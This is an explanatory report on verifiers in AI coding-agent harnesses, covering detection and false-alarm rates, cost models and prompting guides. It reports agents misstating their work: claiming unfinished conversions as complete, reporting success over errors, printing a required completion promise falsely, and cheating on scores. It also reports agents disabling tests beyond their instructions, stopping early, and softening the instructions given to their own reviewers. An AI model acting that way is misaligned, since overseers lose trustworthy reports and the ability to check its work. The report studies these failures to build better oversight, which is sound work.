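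The gap between this result and the 3.9 to 6.6 points that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same benchmark has at least two possible causes. Their verifiers ran the code rather than only reading it, and they deliberately chose some tasks with room for improvement, while a full benchmark contains many tasks that an agent solves easily or can't solve at all. A team that adds a reading-only reviewer to a strong agent can probably expect a gain closer to 1.2 points.

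A reviewer that only reads can catch faults that tests don't cover. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes agents that make routine changes to code across thousands of software components. Ordinary programs first format, build and test each change. A model then compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, the model rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected course in half of those cases. The most common reason was that the agent had gone beyond its instructions, for example by tidying up code nobody had asked it to touch or switching off unreliable tests.

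Spotify hasn't yet evaluated the judge, so its detection and false-alarm rates can't be calculated from these figures. A quarter of the sessions may really have gone wrong, or the judge may have rejected many good changes and missed some bad ones. A successful correction may also mean only that the judge accepted the second version.

If the rejections are mostly right, the judge is useful even when the agent doesn't fix the problem. About one session in eight ends with an objection that the agent couldn't resolve. Spotify considers an agent that produces no change a minor annoyance, since a person can do the work by hand. It worries most about a change that passes every test but does the wrong thing, because reviewers struggle to spot one among thousands of changes and it can break a live service if merged.

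## How verifiers miss errors or are misled

Verifiers miss some errors because they lack the tools or knowledge to find them. They miss others they could have found because their instructions or the agent's description of the work led them to check something else. A stronger model or better tools can address the first problem but may do little about the second.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 account by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example of a capable model overlooking an obvious flaw. Greenblatt, who was working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had agents write questions meant to require linking several facts, but the first version gave away one of the linking facts in the question itself. When he asked the AI to show him some of the data, it showed a tidy sample without mentioning the problem, but it pointed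 out the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

A harness maker can diagnose a missed error by showing the verifier the work again and asking about the fault directly. If the verifier still misses the fault, it needs better evidence or a stronger model. If it finds the fault at once, its instructions need changing. The harness maker should also ask the same question about a sound version of the work, because the verifier may say yes to any leading question.

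### Tests that don't test the requirement

An agent can run many commands without testing what matters. In one design that Zhang and colleagues tried, the harness sent agents a reminder after each edit, and they ran a command within two turns of 90% to 97% of these reminders. But in a task that required a faster database query, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that the new query gave the same output and overlooked the running-time requirement.

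Greenblatt describes a larger case. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one part can wait while others continue, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program calling the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its closing message, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

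He also found that agents avoided running a product from end to end, even when he asked them to, and wrote narrow unit tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests lowered the agents' rewards in training. If he is right, a verifier that runs on the same model may have the same habit.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from one obvious remedy, making the verifier work from the task's requirements instead of the agent's claims. They compared the two approaches in four pairs of results, two on each coding benchmark. Working from the requirements gave the larger gain in three pairs, by one to one and a half points, and the smaller gain in the fourth, by about two. Differences this small could be due to chance. In all of these designs the verifier could run the product, which may matter more than whether it starts from the requirements or the claims. The more specific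 instruction to look at the rendered product did help on visual tasks.

### Verifiers that approve what they should reject

A verifier can also examine the right thing and still be too lenient, as Anthropic's evaluator was when it found real faults and dismissed them. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports a similar tendency, which it calls "agreement bias", in models that read both text and images and judge whether an agent's run achieved its task. These models tended to approve flawed runs, even with carefully written instructions and extra reasoning before the verdict. Yet they could describe well what a good run should look like, so they had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply.

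The proposed remedy is to have the model first write down what it would expect from a successful run, then judge the actual run against those expectations. *Let's Think in Two Steps* reports that this substantially improves the verdicts. The method probably works because the model sets a standard before it judges, so it is less likely to adjust the standard to fit the run. It should help less when the model's expectations are wrong, and a verifier that applies them too strictly could reject a valid but unusual solution.

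Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly straightforward work if he told it to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions. On harder work, he saw several recurring problems:

- When the working agent started the reviewer itself, it sometimes wrote instructions that led to a much less critical review. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to a general habit of playing down problems, which the model learned in training.
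- Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had achieved results it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
- Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if he hadn't told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

Cheating here means improving the apparent result in a way the task clearly didn't intend. Runs that cheated often looked better while achieving less, so a reviewer could misjudge a project's real progress. In one case, Greenblatt had several agents try different approaches to raising the same score, then asked a model to describe the differences between the approaches and merge them. One of the agents was cheating blatantly. The merging model didn't clearly flag this, and he wasted time having it tune the combined version. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed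 it.

Agents also sometimes failed to fix problems that a reviewer had correctly identified. When an AI reviewer said that part of a task was missing, the agent would often reply that this was future work, a documented limitation, or impossible in the time available, even though there was no time limit. The reviewer often accepted these excuses. The agent responded much better when a human user merely hinted that something was missing. Greenblatt had some success with a separate planning agent that reviewed the result and created a new task for whatever was missing.

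This is one researcher's experience, with no counts or comparison group. Greenblatt gives agents very difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and often leaves the agents unsupervised for long periods. He says these conditions make the problems more common and easier to notice. Some people told him that such overselling was less severe in OpenAI's Codex.

### What helped, and how readers responded

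Greenblatt's impression is that instructions and extra reviews tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of a related aspect. He had to use his own judgement to design each fix, and he expects a general-purpose solution to do worse. Defining cheating explicitly, having agents keep track of it and periodically reviewing the work for it reduced the worst cases, but agents still overstated their progress in milder ways.

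If the harness starts the review with fixed instructions, the working agent can't soften them. Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement in all four of their review designs. Their results show that it can work, but not how much it contributes, because they didn't test reviews that the agent started.

The evidence is mixed on whether to withhold the agent's account from the verifier. On coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage in showing the verifier only the changes. On visual tasks, raters preferred the work produced with changes-only review to the baseline for all seven models, while review with the full record led to worse work for some models. The full record contains both the agent's claims and the evidence of what it did, and the experiment didn't separate them. In the tests of Sauron described earlier, access to the record greatly improved detection. A harness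 that removes the agent's summary but keeps its commands and their output might get most of the benefit of both approaches, though neither experiment tested this setup.

Sauron worked from written criteria, so its high detection rate also supports telling a verifier what to look for. But its templated faults are much easier to define in advance than the errors that can occur in the open-ended research Greenblatt often assigns.

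In the online discussion of Greenblatt's post, an employee of an AI company largely accepted his description and concluded that the problems were more common than they had thought. The employee argued that the models were following simple learned habits rather than strategically deceiving anyone, since the models generally admitted their mistakes when asked. Another reader compared the behaviour to how people play down mistakes in a large organisation, and suggested that it might be easier to correct in an AI.

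A programmer reported similar behaviour in everyday coding, which suggests that it isn't limited to extreme tasks. Several times a week, Opus 4.6 would break something and then dismiss the failing test as an existing problem, almost never checking whether the test had failed before. In a loop, the harness could check such a claim without a model by running the test on the earlier version of the code.

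The evidence about later models is thin. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a few days after the post, and one reader found it less likely to complete only part of a task. Another noted that Anthropic's announcement claimed improvements in many of the behaviours Greenblatt had described. Greenblatt was sceptical of similar claims about Claude Mythos Preview, partly because it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but expected similar ones to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. These reports mostly concern how agents behave while working, so they don't show whether newer models are harder to mislead as reviewers.

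### Faults that aren't there

A verifier that looks harder for faults can report faults that don't exist. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* using CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise answers, mainly code. The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors then rated critiques of the code on whether they identified the inserted bug and whether they raised invented or trivial problems.

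CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also raised many more invented problems and trivial objections. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by a score that combined its quality with a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also raised more false ones. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best.

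Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, although still more than people working without it. In an agent loop, the main agent has to do that filtering. McAleese and colleagues also used CriticGPT to re-examine ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people found it serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. That is four times as often as a second rater without critiques gave such answers a similarly low rating. Still, three quarters of CriticGPT's flags pointed to nothing that serious.

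CriticGPT is more than two years old and reviewed only short programs, but more recent measurements show a similar problem. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a correct and a faulty version of more than 700 short programs. The models had to decide, without running each program, whether it met its written requirement. In one condition they gave only a verdict, and in another they also had to explain any rejection and fix the code.

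The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on two of the three benchmarks.

| Reviewer | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 35.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
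| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 74.7 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 48.8 | 60.9 | 74.3 |

Asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false-alarm rate for every model on all three benchmarks. The models usually also accepted fewer faulty programs. On MBPP, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none with the longer prompt, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

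The longer prompt asked for the verdict first, so writing the explanation probably didn't change the models' verdicts. It asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no, which may have implied that there was something to fix. Greenblatt reports that asking an AI to look for issues can have this effect. One model repeatedly asked him to point out the issue he was hinting at, when there was none. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, the head of an AI security company said that when its AI scanner found nothing wrong, it tended to report things that weren't problems, such as a missing login on a service designed to work without one.

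The rates in the table are probably higher than a good verifier's would be today, because most of the models are old and none could run the code. Many MBPP tasks also have one-sentence descriptions, so some rejections may reflect a reasonable reading of a vague requirement.

False alarms do more harm when another agent acts on them automatically. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how a reviewing agent could report a security hole that doesn't exist, causing a second agent to write an unnecessary and invalid patch. A reviewer might also flag a company's secure encryption code only because it looks unlike the open-source code in its training data. Both cases are hypothetical, and the paper doesn't measure how often they occur.

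Zhang and colleagues tested completion gates that reject all work, right or wrong. When the rejection was sent as a user message, agents changed files in 86% to 96% of runs. More than half of the Terminal-Bench runs passed without any added checking, so agents must often have changed work that was already right, although some changes may only have added test files. Average accuracy still rose by 2.1 points with one gate and 6.0 with another. Unnecessary changes can therefore do little damage if the agent usually avoids breaking correct work.

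### Asking for evidence of a fault

Jin and Chen propose using the reviewer's own fix to test its complaint. The harness runs the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that stay within the written requirement. If the original passes every test and the fix doesn't change the results, the tests don't support the complaint. The earlier results from OpenAI's code reviewer also support letting reviewers run programs.

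The reasons the models gave for rejecting correct code suggest how far running the code can help. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of these explanations and found that 48% claimed faulty logic and 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as counting one item too many. For most such claims, the verifier could be asked for an input that makes the program fail. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, and 12% misread one that was. Running the code won't resolve disputes about what the task requires, so the verifier should also have to quote the sentence in the task that the work violates. Complaints about style and speed were comparatively rare, so telling a verifier to ignore them would remove few false alarms.

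### Revisions that please the judge

Repeated revision can also make the work look better to the verifier without improving it. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this with college application essays. One model acted as both author and judge, using separate prompts but the same written criteria. The judge scored each draft and suggested improvements, and the author revised each essay five times. Human raters with humanities backgrounds scored the drafts on the same criteria. They did not see the judge's comments, and no rater saw more than one version of the same essay.

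With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high at the end, when the human scores fell. Both the judge and the human raters saw continued improvement in grammar and punctuation, but human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few. Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and judge, being the same model, misread the criteria in the same ways, so the revisions moved towards text that only the model considered good.

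A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as a judge doesn't by itself explain the inflation. The inflation appeared when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three instead of one. When they saw different numbers, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was not statistically significant, although with 23 essays the experiment could have missed a small gap. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human raters did find that its later drafts improved.

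These models are old, and judging essay quality is far more subjective than checking whether a program runs. The result still supports starting the verifier in a fresh context each round, particularly when it grades against a rubric. Zhang and colleagues' multi-round verifiers kept their earlier checklists, but they also retested the product, which gave them new evidence besides their previous judgments.

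Giving a reviewer a fresh context may not be enough to prevent errors in its judgment when agents keep working towards a reviewer's approval. Greenblatt noticed that when a long-running system used periodic reviews to decide what to do next, later reviews of the project seemed less accurate, even when they were of a different kind. He suspects that work shaped to satisfy one reviewer also becomes more convincing to others. He gives no measurements, but a harness maker could look for the effect by having people grade a sample of finished work and keeping the grades from the agents.

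## When a check is worth its cost, and how far instructions convey it

Checking work that is already right wastes effort, even with a good verifier, and a false alarm can prompt a repair that damages the work. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the work is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong result would do, and how well the verifier and the repairs perform.

### The value of one check

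The numbers in the round formula are enough to work this out for a single round. Let L now stand for the loss from delivering a wrong result (it stood for the limit on accuracy before), and let c be the cost of the check, including any revision it sets off. The check turns a share (1 − a)sr of all tasks from wrong to right, and a share afb from right to wrong. Its average value is therefore

value = L[(1 − a)sr − afb] − c

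At the same invented rates as before (s = 0.6, r = 0.5, f = 0.1, b = 0.2), one round of checking raised the 70% agent's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points. If each wrong answer loses $100, that check is worth up to $7.60 per task. For an agent that gets 95% right, checking 100 tasks repairs 1.5 answers on average and breaks 1.9, so checking loses an average of 40 cents per task before counting the cost of running it.

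The check breaks even when the agent's accuracy is

a* = (sr − c/L) / (sr + fb)

A $1 check breaks even when the agent's accuracy is 90.6% if a wrong result costs $100, and 62.5% if it costs $10. The break-even accuracy a* can't exceed 93.75% at any stakes, because at that limit revisions break as many results as they fix. Important work is therefore worth checking only if the revisions are safe. If the agent reproduces each reported failure before changing anything, and this lowers b to 0.02, a check at 95% accuracy is worth up to $1.31 when a wrong result costs $100.

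The formula assigns the same loss to a wrong result whether or not the verifier flagged it. Each check is worth more than the formula estimates if the harness holds back flagged work that the agent can't repair.

A user can say roughly what a mistake would cost, and a harness maker can measure the price of a check and estimate the verifier's rates from past tasks. The agent's accuracy, a, is harder to estimate because it changes from task to task, and an agent that decides when to check has to estimate it for its own work. If a check costs $1, skipping it when a is really 70% gives up $6.60, while running it when a is really 95% wastes $1.40, so an agent with a poor estimate of a should lean towards checking.

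A good estimate matters most when checks are expensive. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it gets 98% of the easy ones and 42% of the hard ones right. If a check costs $1, checking every task gains $6.60 per task, and checking only the hard ones gains $7.78, averaged over all tasks. If a check costs $10, checking every task loses $2.40 per task, while checking only the hard ones still gains $3.28.

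### When a better model makes a check unnecessary

The engineer behind Anthropic's music program found that whether checking was worthwhile changed from one model to the next. The first version of the harness ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its evaluator caught significant problems throughout each build. The engineer then tried to simplify the harness by cutting most of it at once, but the results got worse and it was unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, which was another reason to simplify.

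The new model, Opus 4.6, no longer needed its work divided into stages, so the evaluator moved to the end of the build. The evaluator was overhead on tasks the model could do reliably on its own, but it still found real faults, including the missing recording function, when the work was near the limit of the model's ability. That build took about four hours and $124.

The engineer concluded that an evaluator is "not a fixed yes-or-no decision", and that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. Those assumptions go out of date as models improve. In the worked example, a verifier worth $7.60 when the agent is 70% accurate does harm at 95%, even though the verifier's own rates stay the same. The engineer reached these conclusions by reading runs and didn't measure accuracy with and without the evaluator, so the engineer's report doesn't show when an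 evaluator stops being worth using for any kind of task.

### Another check or another attempt

The computing used for a check could instead be used for another attempt. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses on maths and science questions, with equal computing for each. One method, majority voting, takes the most common of many answers from a model. The other generates fewer answers, has the model judge each one several times, and picks the answer with the best average verdict.

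If the model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is proportional to

S(1 + λV)

In the main experiment, a check could be twice as long as a solution, so eight solutions with 32 checks each could take as much compute as 520 unchecked solutions.

Earlier comparisons of checking with majority voting counted only the solutions generated. By that count, Llama-3.1-8B with 32 checks per solution matched voting using a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues also counted the checks, checking needed eight times as much computation to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checking needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to score 2.5% higher.

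Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so checking was the better use of a large budget. Checks helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%. This fits the value formula, since hard problems leave more errors to catch. In the best split, the number of solutions grew in proportion to the budget raised to the power 0.57, and the number of checks per solution to the budget raised to the power 0.39. A budget ten times larger should therefore go to about 3.7 times as many solutions, with about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

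The costs are different for agents that write programs. In the Terminal-Bench trial of 17 designs, a review and the revisions it prompted added 13% to 25% to the cost of a run, whereas a second attempt would have roughly doubled it. Majority voting is also hard to apply to programs, because two correct ones can have almost no code in common. The verifiers in the maths experiments only read and scored, so they gave the agent no findings to act on. A fair test of a verifier still has to include what the same money would have bought in further attempts.

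Whether a check is worth the computation also depends on the verifier. A verifier that Singhi and colleagues trained for the task matched the accuracy of one without that training, using as little as a sixteenth of the computation. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports further improvements from scoring on a finer scale, repeating the evaluation and splitting it into separate criteria, which made it easier to pick the best of several attempts at long tasks.

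Other recent work studies how to allocate a limited number of checks. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) first uses fixed rules to discard impossible steps in a solution, then ranks the remaining steps and sends more verifier calls to the uncertain ones. On the MATH benchmark of competition problems, this approach scored higher than majority voting and two other standard methods with 44% fewer verifier calls. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) also treats verification as a limited resource, and considers separate verifiers for separate requirements, such as consistent numbers and valid logic.

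### Learning which verifier to trust

*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) studies a system that must decide how to check answers as they arrive. The system has several cheap verifiers and one expensive source of truth, called the oracle. The paper's algorithm, OMVV, learns which verifier to use and when to consult the oracle.

For each answer, OMVV picks one cheap verifier at random, favouring those that have done well for their price. The verifier scores the answer, and OMVV measures what share of the model's other answers to the same question agree with it. OMVV then uses past oracle verdicts to estimate from these two numbers how likely the answer is to be right. It accepts the answer if the estimate is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the estimate is below a lower one, and sends it to the oracle otherwise.

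OMVV also sends the oracle a random sample of the answers it has already accepted or rejected. Without these audits, it could keep accepting wrong answers undetected. The upper threshold moves each time the oracle finds an answer wrong. If the target is to accept at most 20% of wrong answers, the threshold rises by 0.8 of a step when OMVV accepted the wrong answer and falls by 0.2 of a step when it didn't, so the movements balance when OMVV accepts one wrong answer in five. Verdicts from audits get more weight, in inverse proportion to how often OMVV audits. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers that OMVV rejects.

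Hajihashemi and Shen prove two guarantees for OMVV. First, with high probability, both error rates stay within their targets plus a margin that shrinks as verdicts accumulate, even if the questions change in subject or difficulty. Second, the average penalty, which combines a verifier's price with the error in its estimates, approaches that of the best single verifier chosen with hindsight. The second guarantee compares OMVV with always using one verifier, so it doesn't mean OMVV finds the right verifier for each question.

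In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question. The cheap verifiers were two small models, Qwen2-1.5B, which cost 0.1 of an oracle query, and Qwen2.5-3B, which cost 0.2. The table compares OMVV with each small model used alone with an earlier method that also has two thresholds. Costs are averages per answer, in oracle queries.

| Task | Accuracy: 1.5B alone | Accuracy: 3B alone | Accuracy: OMVV | Cost: 1.5B alone | Cost: 3B alone | Cost: OMVV |
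|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.8% | 69.8% | 73.3% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.5% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Trivia | 80.3% | 80.5% | 83.3% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 92.7% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

OMVV accepted between 14% and 20% of wrong answers, within its target. The single verifiers accepted between 26% and 84%.

It's less clear that choosing between verifiers produced these gains. On MATH, OMVV reportedly picked the cheaper verifier 55% of the time on easy problems and 19% on hard ones. Those rates don't fit the reported cost, because picking the cheaper verifier at most 55% of the time would bring the combined cost of the verifiers and the oracle to at least 0.34 per answer, about the same as the 3B verifier alone. OMVV also kept its lead when easy and hard problems alternated one by one, which left it almost no time to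 adapt. Much of the improvement may come from using agreement between answers, which the single-verifier method apparently didn't do.

For an agent harness, the oracle might be a slow test suite or a person. The audits are the easiest part to copy. If a harness reviews only work flagged as doubtful, its reviews don't show how often the rest is wrong. If it also reviews a random one in 20 of the tasks it would have let through, it gradually builds an estimate of a for each kind of task without relying on the agent's own assessment.

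### How well models predict their own errors

An agent could decide when to check its work, without relying on the harness, if it knew when it was likely to be wrong. The evidence on whether agents know this is mostly indirect. Lu and colleagues found that the better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers written by itself or by other models from its own family. Better solvers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. They also gained no more than weaker solvers did from checking their own answers.

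Lu and colleagues asked models to judge finished answers, not to predict their own success. Still, a model that approves more of its wrong answers will probably overestimate its accuracy. A stronger model therefore needs fewer checks but may judge poorly which tasks still need one.

A verifier's stated confidence can be just as uninformative. In the MATH experiment, the two small Qwen models scored wrong answers at about 0.83 out of 1 on average, so Hajihashemi and Shen fitted the scores to past results before using them.

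Greenblatt's account for Redwood Research describes agents that almost never volunteered doubts about their own work. They confidently reported success or blamed failure on something outside their control. One agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. When Greenblatt later asked why the machines didn't work, the agent turned out to know that the script had failed. When he asked agents whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't.

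Asking the agent a question can therefore supply part of the missing estimate. But the agent doesn't ask itself that question at the right moment, or doesn't act on the answer, so putting the question in the prompt seems like an obvious fix.

### From a skill file to a stop hook

Greenblatt tried this in several forms, each stricter than the last, because his agents kept stopping before they finished large tasks. He began with a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load for a certain kind of work. The skill strongly instructed the agent to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the agent often ignored it.

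He then wrote an exit checklist that made the agent check whether it had followed its instructions. This helped somewhat. Requiring the agent to start a reviewer subagent helped more, although the agent often responded to the reviewer's findings with excuses.

The agent still didn't follow the checklist properly until he enforced it with a stop hook, which runs when the agent tries to finish. The hook let the agent exit only if it printed a set sentence promising that it had completed the task and the whole checklist. The hook could test only whether the sentence was there, and sometimes the agent printed it when it wasn't true.

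Greenblatt also had to close several loopholes. The agent would fix some of the problems it found partway through the checklist and skip the remaining steps, so he made it start again from the top each time. It recorded problems as future work, so he insisted that it fix them. Any mention of time or a budget gave it a reason to hurry, and he suggests setting budgets higher than one would otherwise want.

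With Opus 4.6, the very thorough checklist now made results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without it, the agent skipped parts of the task for no good reason. Greenblatt knew of no wording that reliably produced something in between. He settled on a lighter checklist and moved the remaining checks into the software that manages his agents, which has another AI review the work and, if necessary, starts a new worker in a fresh context. This mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and more bloated.

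Greenblatt changed several things at once, so the effect of each is uncertain, but his experience does show why the form of a rule matters. Unlike a hook that waits for a promise, a hook that runs the tests and reads the result doesn't rely on the agent's honesty. Anthropic's course material likewise puts the instruction to run the tests and show the output in the project's standing instructions, but recommends a hook where an organisation needs a guarantee. For bug fixes, it has the agent write a failing test that reproduces the bug before starting the repair, so the agent can't satisfy the rule with a test that would have passed anyway.

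### Advice that changes with the model

Model makers' prompting guides now describe these tendencies for each model, and their advice differs because the models behave differently. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions such as "use a subagent to verify", along with separate verification steps left over in older harnesses, because Opus 5 checks its own work without being told. According to Anthropic, these additions use more tokens without improving quality. Opus 5 also starts subagents more readily than its predecessors, so the guide suggests a hard limit on their number and offers a sample instruction not to use them for double-checking.

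According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra may delegate to subagents less often than a developer wants, but it may test small coding changes more broadly than the task requires. OpenAI supplies wording to encourage delegation and separate wording to restrain testing.

The same model can do too much in some cases and too little in others. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model sometimes adds more test files than a change needs. On long unsupervised tasks, it may stop early, describing the next step without taking it or asking permission for work the user has already requested. When set to think less, it looks things up less often and answers more from memory.

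| Model | Checking and testing | Use of subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Forceful instructions can make them overuse tools | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Checks unprompted; instructions to verify cause too much checking | More than earlier models; limit it |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | More than earlier models; use them often, but say when |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | May keep too many tests; may stop too early | Main agent may wait idly for them |
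| GPT-6 Astra | May test too broadly on small changes | May use them too little |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. According to the guide, developers wrote phrases such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for models that used tools too rarely. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to standing instructions, so the same phrases make them use tools too often, and Anthropic recommends plainer wording. The advice on Fable 5 is also Anthropic's.

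Instructions to the verifier can go out of date as well. Anthropic's general advice is to have a reviewer flag only problems that affect correctness or the requirements. But Opus 5 may take a request for only severe problems so literally that it reports fewer real problems. The Anthropic guide therefore recommends asking it to report every problem it finds, then filtering the list in a second pass.

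None of these guides publishes the measurements behind its advice on checking. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but that figure covers all the instructions, not just the ones about checking.

The value formula suggests why the Opus 5 advice could be right for ordinary work. An agent that checks as it goes has already removed the errors it can see, and a verifier running on the same model may miss many of the rest. Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time after its own checks. A verifier that still catches 60% of the remaining errors is worth up to $1.20 per task, but one that catches only 20% loses 80 cents. A verifier with different evidence, or from another model family, might keep the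 higher detection rate, but the Opus 5 guide doesn't cover that case.

### Checking too little, too much or in the wrong place

An agent can fail to check at all, check something that doesn't matter, or check far more than the task needs. These failures need different remedies, and an instruction meant to fix one can make another worse.

A missing check is the easiest failure to correct from outside the agent. Anyone reading the log can see that the agent ran no check, and a harness can force it to run one. The earlier trials of reminders and completion gates mostly targeted this failure, since agents rarely checked an edit unprompted.

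Requiring a check doesn't help if the agent checks the wrong thing. Greenblatt's unfinished conversion to asynchronous code passed all its tests, so a rule requiring passing tests would have approved it. If a check can't detect the errors that are present, s is zero, and the formula leaves only the check's cost and the damage from false alarms. With the example rates and an accuracy of 70%, such a check loses $1.40 per task, not counting the cost of running it. The agent can also report the passed check in its closing message, which gives the reader false reassurance. To prevent this, instructions must say what the check should cover, and writing them takes knowledge of the task.

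Excessive checking is harder to recognise, because a check that finds nothing 19 times in 20 may be wasteful for a website's wording but well worth running on a payment system. OpenAI advises keeping short tasks in the main agent, and OpenAI's *Subagents* notes that every subagent does its own model and tool work. This guidance limits the work spent on checking, but a short change can still be dangerous.

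Written rules work best when they depend on something the agent or the harness can observe. A harness can detect whether a change touches payment code, whether a command returned an error, and how full the context is. A filling context may be a useful warning sign, because Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.6 tended to start cutting corners at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Anthropic's remedy for Fable 5.1's early stopping also relies on something observable. It instructs the model to look at its last paragraph before finishing and, if the paragraph is a plan or a promise, to do the work now.

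OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of such rules. It tells the model not to write tests for reversible changes with little impact, which partly reflects how much harm a mistake would do. It also tells the model to run the tests that suit the change, and to test further only after new changes, failures or "unresolved concerns". New changes and failures appear in the log, but a concern can prompt more testing only if the model has one, and the agents Greenblatt worked with almost never mentioned any.

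## Training models to check at the right times

If prompting can't get an agent to notice when its work needs checking, a model maker can try to train the habit. Training can separately improve verification, repair, and the checking policy, which is how the agent tends to decide when and what to check. Better verification raises the detection rate s and lowers the false-alarm rate f. Better repair raises r, the chance of fixing a flagged error, and lowers b, the chance of breaking correct work. A better checking policy can help even if all four rates stay the same, because it directs checks to the work most likely to be wrong.

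Some of the methods below use imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce example runs. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

### Learning to verify

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen and colleagues trained three small Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own answers to maths problems. At each training step, the model writes eight answers to every problem in a batch, and a simple program marks them against the known solutions. The researchers discard malformed answers and any problem the model got wrong every time. From the rest, they pick equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread over many problems. The model then sees a problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is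 right. It is rewarded only for a correct verdict. Without the equal split, a model could score well by always giving the same verdict, because most answers are wrong early in training and right later on.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the skill carried over to other models' work by having the trained models judge solutions written by a DeepSeek model. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

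| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The smallest model gained 17 points from learning to verify. The largest gained five, compared with over four from learning only to solve problems. Three sizes of one model family are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives little reason to expect a large benefit in the much bigger models that run coding agents.

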